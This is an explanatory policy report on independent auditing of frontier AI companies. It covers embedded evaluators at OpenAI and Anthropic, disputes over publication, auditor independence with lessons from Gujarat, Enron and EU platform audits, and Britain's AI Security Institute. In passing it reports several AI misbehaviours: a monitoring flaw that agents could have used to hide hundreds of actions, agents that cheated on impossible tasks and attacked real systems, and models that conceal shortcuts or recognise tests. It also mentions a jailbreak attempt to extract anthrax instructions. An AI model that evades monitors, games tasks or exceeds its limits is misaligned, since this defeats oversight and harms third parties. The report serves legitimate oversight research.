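An embedded evaluator works inside the company for longer and with access closer to that of its staff. OpenAI tried this on a small scale from 21 July to 11 August that year, when METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, but they could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. An outsider with only the public interface could hardly have found that flaw. OpenAI told the researchers that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they did not verify the fixes.

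Anthropic went further in October. According to Reuters, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the technical design of Anthropic's models. These exclusions protect real interests, but each could keep an auditor from information they need. Customer data may contain the best evidence of misuse. If lawyers handled the company's inquiry into an incident, the findings may be privileged. An evaluator who does not know a model's design may find it harder to judge how much of its reasoning the model writes out.

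Anthropic is developing three tiers of access and publication rights for evaluators. Those in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. The third and highest tier, which includes METR, has similar publication rights and employee-like access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. This is a sensible way to build trust, but it also means that SecureBio is reviewing a company that will soon decide whether to move it to a higher tier.

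On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, linking them to the promise of independent assessment it had made in the White House Accord. Each has a limited task:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether the safeguards would catch them.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. OpenAI also intends a second METR assessment, of its monitors.
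- Transluce, a research lab, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of them.

OpenAI says that assessors receive access to some of the resources its researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on each assessment's needs. However, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

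Anthropic and OpenAI have both brought in few people for the size of the job. Stein and colleagues put one deep-access test at 10 to 100 person-months. Apollo's team has 24 person-months in total, enough for one such test near the low end. The six METR employees at Anthropic would need about two to 17 months for one. Each team can learn a great deal about a few questions, but neither could examine a whole company.

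### The dispute over publication

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the private negotiations who said that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of these people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

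Both companies objected to this account. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods and conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it would keep the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

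The companies' main fear is that evaluators will carry trade secrets to a rival, by accident or when they change jobs. Reuters reports that the precautions under discussion included having company employees watch embedded evaluators work, and preventing evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Employees would find it hard to speak frankly to an evaluator who was being watched. Limiting evaluators to one company at a time would slow the spread of expertise, and Apollo Research argues that one advantage of outside evaluators is that they can pool scarce knowledge about deceptive models and apply it at several developers. METR now has agreements with both companies, and a strict ban covering whole organisations would have ruled out one of those agreements.

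Disclosure is harder when the same fact is both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If the chatbot company has invented a profitable training method that also teaches its model to hide mistakes, an evaluator cannot fully explain the danger without describing the method. Apollo says a third party can review the sensitive material and report only the conclusion. Readers then have to trust the evaluator, so they have more need to know how the company might have influenced the wording.

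On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and the limits on access. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter from evaluators that also asks for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

The actual terms varied widely during 2026:

| Engagement | What the company could remove | What evaluators could tell readers about it |
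|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Any of its non-public information | That something was missing, if METR judged it highly relevant |
| Hugging Face inquiry | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Whether important information was missing |
| Pilot on OpenAI's monitoring | Sensitive information from a broad public summary; the full 61-page report stayed private | Nothing |
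| METR at Anthropic | Narrowly defined information, but not the findings themselves | That METR disputed a redaction, without revealing what it hid |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable | How the redactions affected the conclusions |

Apollo also accepted an unusual restriction on interviews. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's statement that it cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored warnings about a model that cheated. Apollo can publish this if it finds emails that confirm it. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can report only that it declined and how this limits the conclusions.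 The rule protects OpenAI from one employee's faulty memory, but it also gives the company control over the evidence that people are least likely to put in writing.

Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements but argues that they fall short of the pledge that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators employee-like access. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, makes the same complaint and adds that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of what it covers. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed.

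The critics are right about access. An employee studying the same questions would not normally need permission to speak to each colleague, and METR's first assessment covers only one training run. The critics' case is weaker on publication, because Apollo's right to explain redactions is similar to METR's at Anthropic, except for what employees say.

Redaction rules also don't address the risk that an evaluator who needs to be invited back may soften a report without being asked. Wijk and colleagues write that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest two remedies that would shift some of the pressure to the company. Independent mediators would settle disputes over access quickly, and auditors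 would draw unfavourable conclusions when a company withheld evidence without a good reason, as financial auditors already can.

### When outside checks should begin

Apollo Research also wants outsiders to assess training runs, because it thinks checking only the final model comes too late. The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence for this. Most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a check limited to finished products would not have covered it. The attack on real systems happened while OpenAI was still testing the agents.

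The risk of deception is another reason for auditors to start early. Apollo will assess four claims at OpenAI: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that demanding tests do not draw out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. An auditor with only the final model could check only the second claim reasonably well, and a model that recognises tests could pass that check anyway. Training records might show that the model was rewarded for concealing a shortcut long before it learned to conceal one from testers.

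It is less clear that outsiders would have understood the records in time to prevent the July attack. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, but they found that agents often started looking for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the tasks were impossible for 30–40% of the programs in the test. Better tasks might have helped as much as an outside review of training. Apollo accepts that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could feasibly learn, but argues that spotting deception takes different skills, which evaluators can afford to build only if many developers accept such reviews.

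Early checks also cannot replace later ones. AISI has recommended testing a model when it overtakes the previous best, in training or in use, and again after major updates or outside discoveries that make it more capable. An auditor therefore needs the right to return after such changes, which a single four-month engagement does not provide.

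## How can an auditor stay independent of the company it audits?

An auditor is independent if the company it audits cannot reward it for a favorable report or punish it for a harsh one. Most companies can do both, because they choose the auditor, pay the bill and decide whether to hire the same firm again. Suppose two firms each offer to audit a chatbot company for $500,000, and the company rejects the one known for harsh reports. Nobody has offered a bribe, but auditors learn that harsh reports lose them business.

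An AI auditor's need for access can threaten its independence more than a fee does. METR took no fee for its Hugging Face inquiry, but it needed OpenAI's records to do the work. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators need a developer's goodwill to see its future models. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a lawmaker behind California's new laws on AI auditors, says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is second-hand, but the investigators in the Hugging Face inquiry admitted to a similar worry in print.

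### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that this conflict corrupts audits, and that a government can do something about it, comes from a two-year experiment on factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution had been required to submit a yearly audit. A private auditor visited each plant in the study three times a year, measured the pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the regulator.

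The plants chose and paid their auditors, though the scheme's rules looked strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. A typical audit cost about 24,000 rupees, while the researchers estimated that an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

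The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 to come under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
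- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that only 41% did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously, with 73% of them falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the engineers found it. The new rules reduced that gap by 23 points, or about 80%.

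Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 in the second year. They reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants that paid them directly. More honest firms signing up for the new scheme therefore can't explain the improvement.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). A few very dirty plants account for part of this effect, which falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator rarely used its toughest penalties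 for small violations, but it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues cannot determine which of the four changes mattered most, because they introduced the first three together and had too few plants to test each one alone. They also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the money and invent the numbers. If engineers check the readings but plants still choose their auditors, auditors can still win business by being known as lenient. An assigned auditor whose fee is too low can't afford to take the samples. There is some separate evidence for two of the changes. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else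 could have caused the rise. The evidence for the engineers' visits is tentative. At plants under the old rules, audit firms reported more accurately if engineers had recently checked one of their clients.

A government that copied only the central fund therefore could not count on Gujarat's results. The experiment is more informative about what fails, because auditors kept filing false reports even though they could stay with a plant for only a limited time and risked losing their certificates.

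### Enron, PIP and Boeing

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. A partner who refused to approve Enron's accounts would have put both fees at risk. The consulting also meant that Andersen was auditing work it had helped to design.

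Auditors can also fail because their job is too narrow. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland, PIP's notified body, had approved the company's quality system. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never examined the implants or PIP's business records. French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010. A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, though they had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. EU law now requires surprise visits to makers of such devices at least once every five years. An AI auditor who reads a developer's release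 policy but never checks which model customers receive could be deceived in the same way.

Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, the US Federal Aviation Administration had handed much of its certification work to Boeing's own employees, with no outside auditor involved. Brundage and colleagues cite an estimate that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. These figures show that many of the people doing the checks did not feel free to object, although an independent inspector might also have missed the fault behind the crashes. In 2020, Congress limited self-certification and strengthened protection for whistleblowers. A regulator that relied on an AI developer's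 own safety staff would need at least similar protections.

### Yearly audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires some technology companies to undergo audits. Under Article 37, platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. Zornetta (2026) presents these audits as an answer to an old complaint that nobody could verify platforms' own transparency reports, which critics saw as public relations. The scheme will soon apply to AI. National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August, with extra duties from January 2027.

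Each platform chooses its own auditor and must verify that the auditor is capable and independent, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, and many of these firms had existing relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the digital services acts first risk assessments*. FTI Consulting audited X, and a smaller firm, Holistic AI, audited Wikipedia. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, two groups that investigate algorithms, had already called the audits "second-party" and asked who would audit the auditors in AlgorithmWatch's *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks*.

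KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the opinions in the first two rounds of audits. KPMG carried out some of these audits, so it is partly describing its own work.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services audited | 19 | 23 |
| Opinions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Opinions on single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
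| Opinions on single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Services with no overall opinion | 11% | 9% |

Nearly every service meets most of its obligations but still fails overall, because one failed obligation is normally enough for a negative overall opinion. If an audit covers 50 obligations and auditors find fault with 6% of them, the average service fails three. The improvement between rounds may be smaller than it looks, since the percentages for individual obligations appear to leave out cases where the auditor reached no conclusion.

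These auditors did criticize the platforms. In the second round, for example, 43% of reports contained a negative opinion on whether platforms promptly told people who had reported illegal content what the decision was and how to challenge it. Companies evidently do not dismiss an auditor over every criticism. Most platforms received a negative overall opinion in the first round, but only two of the 19, X and AliExpress, changed auditors afterward.

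X's switch is more worrying because its first auditor, FTI, had given it negative opinions. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that no other auditor in the first round gave negative opinions on how a platform assessed and reduced its risks to society. FTI found that X had not properly examined how its recommendation system, advertising and content moderation affected those risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, noting that the European Commission was already investigating the same obligations and might disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO, which gave no opinion on the obligations under investigation. According to KPMG, all the opinions BDO did give on individual obligations were positive or positive with comments, but the number of investigations led to a negative opinion overall.

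BDO was following guidance from an accounting industry group that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group argues that the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round, the same approach left AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok without opinions on their handling of risks to society, even though an audit is most useful where a regulator already suspects a problem.

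Even where auditors reached a conclusion, they often checked procedures more than results. The law required platforms to assess risks before introducing a major new feature. Albert found that at least three audits recommended a clearer policy on when to do these assessments, but did not decide whether the platform should already have done one. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how eight platforms handled the rules on labelling influencers' advertisements. The auditors judged all eight compliant, although they had interpreted the obligation differently. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) describes the first reports as repetitive and, in many ways, not very ambitious.

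Auditors could test more of what platforms actually do. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) examines sampling and legal analysis of content as audit methods. An auditor might randomly sample 1,000 posts that users had reported as illegal, ask lawyers to judge each one, and compare their answers with the platform's decisions. This could reveal poor decisions even at a platform with excellent paperwork.

### Who pays and who chooses?

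Companies could pay a levy into a common fund that pays the auditors, so that an auditor's income no longer depends on pleasing one company. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed pooled payment. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists has also endorsed it, comparing AI audits to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Brundage and colleagues also consider payment by insurers, who stand to lose money if an audit understates a risk. They recommend no particular payment model because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform, but in January 2026 they called for progress on the question by the end of the year.

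A fund to pay for frontier AI audits would not need to be large. An AAL-2 audit is estimated to cost at least $1 million, so one audit at each of six companies would cost $6 million or more. Setting the fees is harder. Auditors in Gujarat cut corners when the fee was below the cost of honest work, and a flat fee would underpay the auditor of the most complicated AI company. The fund would also have to cover the auditors' computing, which was expensive even in the short Hugging Face inquiry.

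Auditors have a reason to be lenient if the company still chooses which of them gets paid. A public body can remove that reason by assigning auditors itself. Gujarat could do this at random because dozens of firms did nearly identical work, but AI auditors specialise, and a lottery might send biologists to inspect a company's computing records. Stein and colleagues suggest that an authority appoint firms from a pool according to their expertise. Officials could misuse this power to send a friendly auditor to a favoured company, so a lottery limited to the firms qualified for each job seems safer. Companies would lose some control over who sees their secrets, and might need a right to object to an auditor with a proven conflict of interest.

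Rotation forces a company to change auditors after a fixed period. A new auditor has no friendships at the company and no past approvals to defend. Albert notes that some other EU audit regimes require rotation. But in Gujarat, where auditors had to leave a plant after three years, a reputation for leniency still helped them find the next client. Rotation works much better if someone other than the company picks the successor, since X's change of auditor would have satisfied a simple rotation rule. Rotation also wastes knowledge, because each new team must learn the company from the beginning. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where that learning is expensive. For AI, a term of perhaps three years that the company cannot end early would protect the auditor from dismissal without replacing the team every year.

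### Jobs, shares and consulting

An auditor may go easy on a company because a member of the team hopes to work there. A cooling-off period temporarily bans moves between the auditor and the company in either direction. This can rule out much of the available expertise, because AI developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a long ban would exclude too many experts, a developer's recent employees could do narrow technical work as subcontractors but not lead the audit. This is a reasonable compromise, provided that the lead auditor understands the work well enough to overrule the subcontractors.

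A ban on shares removes one temptation, since an auditor who owns part of a company loses money if a bad report lowers its value. Many AI experts hold shares in unlisted developers, which former employees may be unable to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. They also want strict limits on consulting, the rule that the Enron case most clearly supports. Under a consulting ban, the auditor loses income and the company loses some useful advice, although the company can buy that advice elsewhere.

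Financial regulators sometimes treat a client as a threat to an audit firm's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's yearly fees. A firm whose clients all pay equal fees needs at least ten of them to stay within the 10% limit and seven to stay within the 15% limit. If there were only six frontier developers, a firm that audited all six for equal fees and had no other clients would receive almost 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or auditors with many other clients. Public grants could also make non-profit evaluators less dependent on any one developer.

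### Liability and public refusals

The threat of a lawsuit gives an auditor a reason to be careful even when the client would prefer a quick approval. But a large enough threat drives auditors away. Suppose an audit pays $1 million and carries a 1% chance of a $500 million judgement. The expected loss is $5 million, so a sensible firm declines the job or writes a report too cautious to be useful. If liability is capped at $50 million, the expected loss falls to $500,000 and the firm may accept, but the victims of a bad audit could recover much less. Auditors are also liable only for failing to do what the law requires of them, which was the problem PIP's victims faced in the EU court.

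Brundage and colleagues mention having the lead auditor sign the findings as a simple way to make someone feel responsible. They cite evidence from financial auditing that this improves results.

Publicity can help when a company or auditor quietly abandons an audit. A rule could require a public notice whenever a company refuses to provide evidence or dismisses its auditor, and whenever an auditor resigns or declines to give an opinion. American listed companies already have to report a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one. There is no general equivalent for AI, so a company could have dropped out of METR's *Frontier Risk Report* unnoticed. Public notices cost almost nothing, but they can be ambiguous. An auditor may decline a job because it lacks staff, and a reader might wrongly suspect the company. The notice should therefore give a reason, and the company should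 be free to reply.

### False reassurance

Some critics say that audits can make matters worse by giving bad practice a seal of approval. The implant maker PIP held valid certificates for years while filling implants with the wrong silicone. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in finance, where the public thinks an audit rules out fraud but auditors promise only reasonable assurance. Bauer-Kahan worries that AI companies may commission tests to reassure the public without seriously looking for problems.

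She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in the same Jefferson Public Radio report that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. The DSA audits give both views some support, since the law got reluctant companies audited but many of the audits mostly checked procedures.

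Defenders of audits reply that the report should state its scope and how much confidence it can give. An AAL-1 report, for example, would make clear that the auditor had largely accepted the company's statements as true. That information is useful to a regulator or insurer, but less so to ordinary customers, who may see only the words "independently audited" in an advertisement. Even specialists struggle with long reports. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the DSA documents as legalistic and hard to understand, and Tech Policy Press has built an AI search tool to help people get through them.

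Both the auditor's report and the company's advertising need to be worded clearly. One rule would let a company mention an audit only if it also quoted the auditor's one-sentence conclusion, including its main limit. A conclusion such as "Auditors found no secret training runs in the records they sampled" is much less impressive than "independently audited" but much harder to misunderstand.

The objection is strong when a narrow check is given a broad label. It is weaker as an argument against audits altogether, because without them the public would have only the company's own account. For example, anyone can still read FTI's findings, even though X rejected them.

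### A field with few clients and few auditors

Gujarat's experiment began with 42 audit firms and 473 plants. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. They estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. An auditor that loses one developer as a client may lose much of its work, and most possible replacements for an experienced auditor are already busy.

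That scarcity could help auditors if the law required audits, because a developer that dismissed its auditor might struggle to find another in time. Duflo and colleagues also expect reputation to matter more in concentrated markets, since a well-known auditor has more to lose from a scandal. They add that recent American history shows reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight; Arthur Andersen, a famous firm, is one example.

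The repeat checks could also work for AI audits if a second team had the same access as the first. If an auditor reports 50 findings, five of them false, a second team that repeats ten at random has about a 69% chance of picking at least one false finding. But an AI test is harder to repeat than a pollution reading. Scores from a few attempts vary by chance, so a mismatch does not prove that the first auditor was careless or dishonest. The second team would need the original records as well as its own results.

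Pooled payment carries over less well, because it doesn't remove the fear of losing access. An evaluator paid entirely by a public fund would still have a reason to go easy on the developer if the developer could refuse to let it return. The 200 or more researchers who signed the letter on independent evaluation suggest that developers give several groups the same access as their own safety staff, which would make it harder to punish any one group. A legal right of access would protect the appointed auditor even more, and it seems more urgent in AI than a new way to pay auditors.

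Someone also has to act on honest reports. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants that submitted audits, so managers knew that an accurate reading could bring the same penalty. AI developers will have less reason to fear an honest auditor if no regulator can delay or withdraw a model over the auditor's findings.

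## What has the United Kingdom set up?

The United Kingdom has a public institute, AISI, that tests advanced AI models, a plan to develop a profession of private AI auditors, and a data protection regulator that has audited AI recruitment tools. AISI has far more money than most bodies of its kind, but it depends on developers' consent because the country has no general AI law.

### From taskforce to security institute

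AISI began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small government team led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and Hogarth became its chair.

The government changed the institute's name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, DSIT, then the science and technology department, announced a new team at the institute to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The announcement listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as priorities. Peter Kyle, the minister in charge, said that the institute's work would not change, but his department also said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute has kept a fairly broad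 programme, including its experiments on persuasion, but someone rejected by a biased hiring tool would have to look elsewhere for help.

In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science department. He moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, according to *Machinery of Government changes*, the government's fact sheet on the reorganisation. He could do this without a new law because AISI is a unit inside government. A later prime minister could move it again, narrow its work or close it.

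The move brings AISI closer to the person who can act on its warnings, but also to the people who want AI to succeed. The Cabinet Office now runs AI strategy and promotes AI in public services, and Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, has also served as the Prime Minister's AI adviser. AISI may therefore find it awkward to publish test results that embarrass a supplier the government favours.

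Parliament could provide some outside supervision, but it has had trouble getting a meeting with AISI. The Business and Trade Committee wanted to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and work. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, the committee's chair complained that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, 2026). AISI then offered a date when members would be away.

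### Money, staff and tools

WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's. This implies that AISI's budget is about $80 million a year. The government promised AISI another £120 million in the October 2026 budget.

The same budget paid for two related bodies. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. Separating the investigators from the testers makes sense, since AISI's own test agents attacked real software developers in July. A new biosecurity laboratory will receive £100 million. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology trade association techUK, reports that the wider biosecurity programme will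 also get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the laboratory comes to rely on those credits, the government will have another reason to stay on good terms with two companies whose models it tests.

AISI has more than 100 technical staff, many from AI companies and universities. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. Other staff study safeguards, alignment and control (limiting the damage a misbehaving model can do). AISI also funds outside research on alignment. By February 2026, AISI and its partners had raised £27 million for this and chosen 60 projects.

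AISI's most widely useful product may be Inspect, free model-testing software that it released in May 2024. The main parts of a test in Inspect are a dataset of questions, a solver that determines how the model tackles them, and a scorer that marks the answers. To test the invented chatbot, an evaluator would load the 1,000 weapons requests as the dataset. A simple solver would send each request once, while a more elaborate one might give the model tools or let it try several times. The scorer would then count the refusals.

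Inspect also saves a record of each attempt. A second evaluator could read the thirty answers that got through, replace a scorer that had wrongly marked a vague answer as a refusal, or run the same test on the next version of the chatbot. Evaluators can keep their questions private even though the software is public.

### Testing by invitation

Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a copy of a minister's written answer, says that AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, some before release and some after. The testing was voluntary. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a few organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

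The government says this cooperation makes models safer. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in March 2026 that AISI had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed before release. He did not say how many. Developers have good reason to accept this help, because AISI's experts find problems for them and cannot punish them for those problems.

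But AISI has no legal right to see a model and no power to stop its release. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), a summary of a report by members of both Houses of Parliament, adds that the country's regulators cannot test or block AI systems before release.

An MP asked in January 2026 what the government could do if AISI concluded that a model might seriously help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Narayan replied that Britain regulates AI at the point of use. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), his examples were laws on dangerous chemicals and biological agents, and a procurement law that can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts. Those laws could stop a ministry from buying the model and help the police catch someone who used it to make a weapon, but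 Narayan named no power to keep the model off the market.

It is also hard to find out which developers cooperate. When an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, Narayan said that the government does not give a running commentary on testing. He gave a similar answer in March about Grok, xAI's chatbot, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, 2026). This secrecy protects companies that share nothing as much as those that share unreleased models, so customers cannot reward the careful ones.

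The secrecy also makes AISI hard to judge. In a Commons debate in May, published by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that AISI's analysis before release had not prevented Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. Outsiders cannot tell from the government's answers whether AISI tested Grok and missed the problem, warned xAI and was ignored, or never saw the model. AISI would need better tests in the first case, more power in the second and access to the model in the third.

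In September 2026 Anthropic did not give AISI its new Mythos 5.1 model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* describes a report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

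De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and still had early access to some of the most capable models. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not name all the models, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. Asked whether the access would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

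AISI had spent three years building trust with developers, but one request from the White House was apparently enough to interrupt its access to a leading model. A larger budget cannot protect its access from such requests.

### A market for private auditors

AISI examines only the most advanced models. The government hopes private firms will provide assurance for the thousands of ordinary products built on those models, and it has tried to help that market grow since 2021. In December that year the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a government advisory body, published a roadmap for an AI assurance industry. The centre expected companies to pay for checks on their AI systems much as they already paid for financial audits and cybersecurity tests.

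The government's figures for this market come from a May 2024 study by the consultancy Frontier Economics. The study counted 524 firms that sold AI assurance in Britain and estimated that they contributed about £1 billion in gross value added, the value of what firms produce minus what they spend on goods and services from others. Only 84 of the firms specialised in AI assurance. The rest also sold other services, so the £1 billion estimate depends on how much of a large consultancy's work is counted as AI assurance. The government has forecast that the market will grow to more than £6.5 billion by 2035, which would require growth of about 18% a year for 11 years.

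A bigger market would not necessarily produce better audits. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, identified four obstacles: uneven quality, a shortage of skills, poor access to information and too little innovation. The roadmap considered three ways to raise quality. If a hospital hired a firm to audit the nurse-ranking tool, each would have someone outside the firm check something different.

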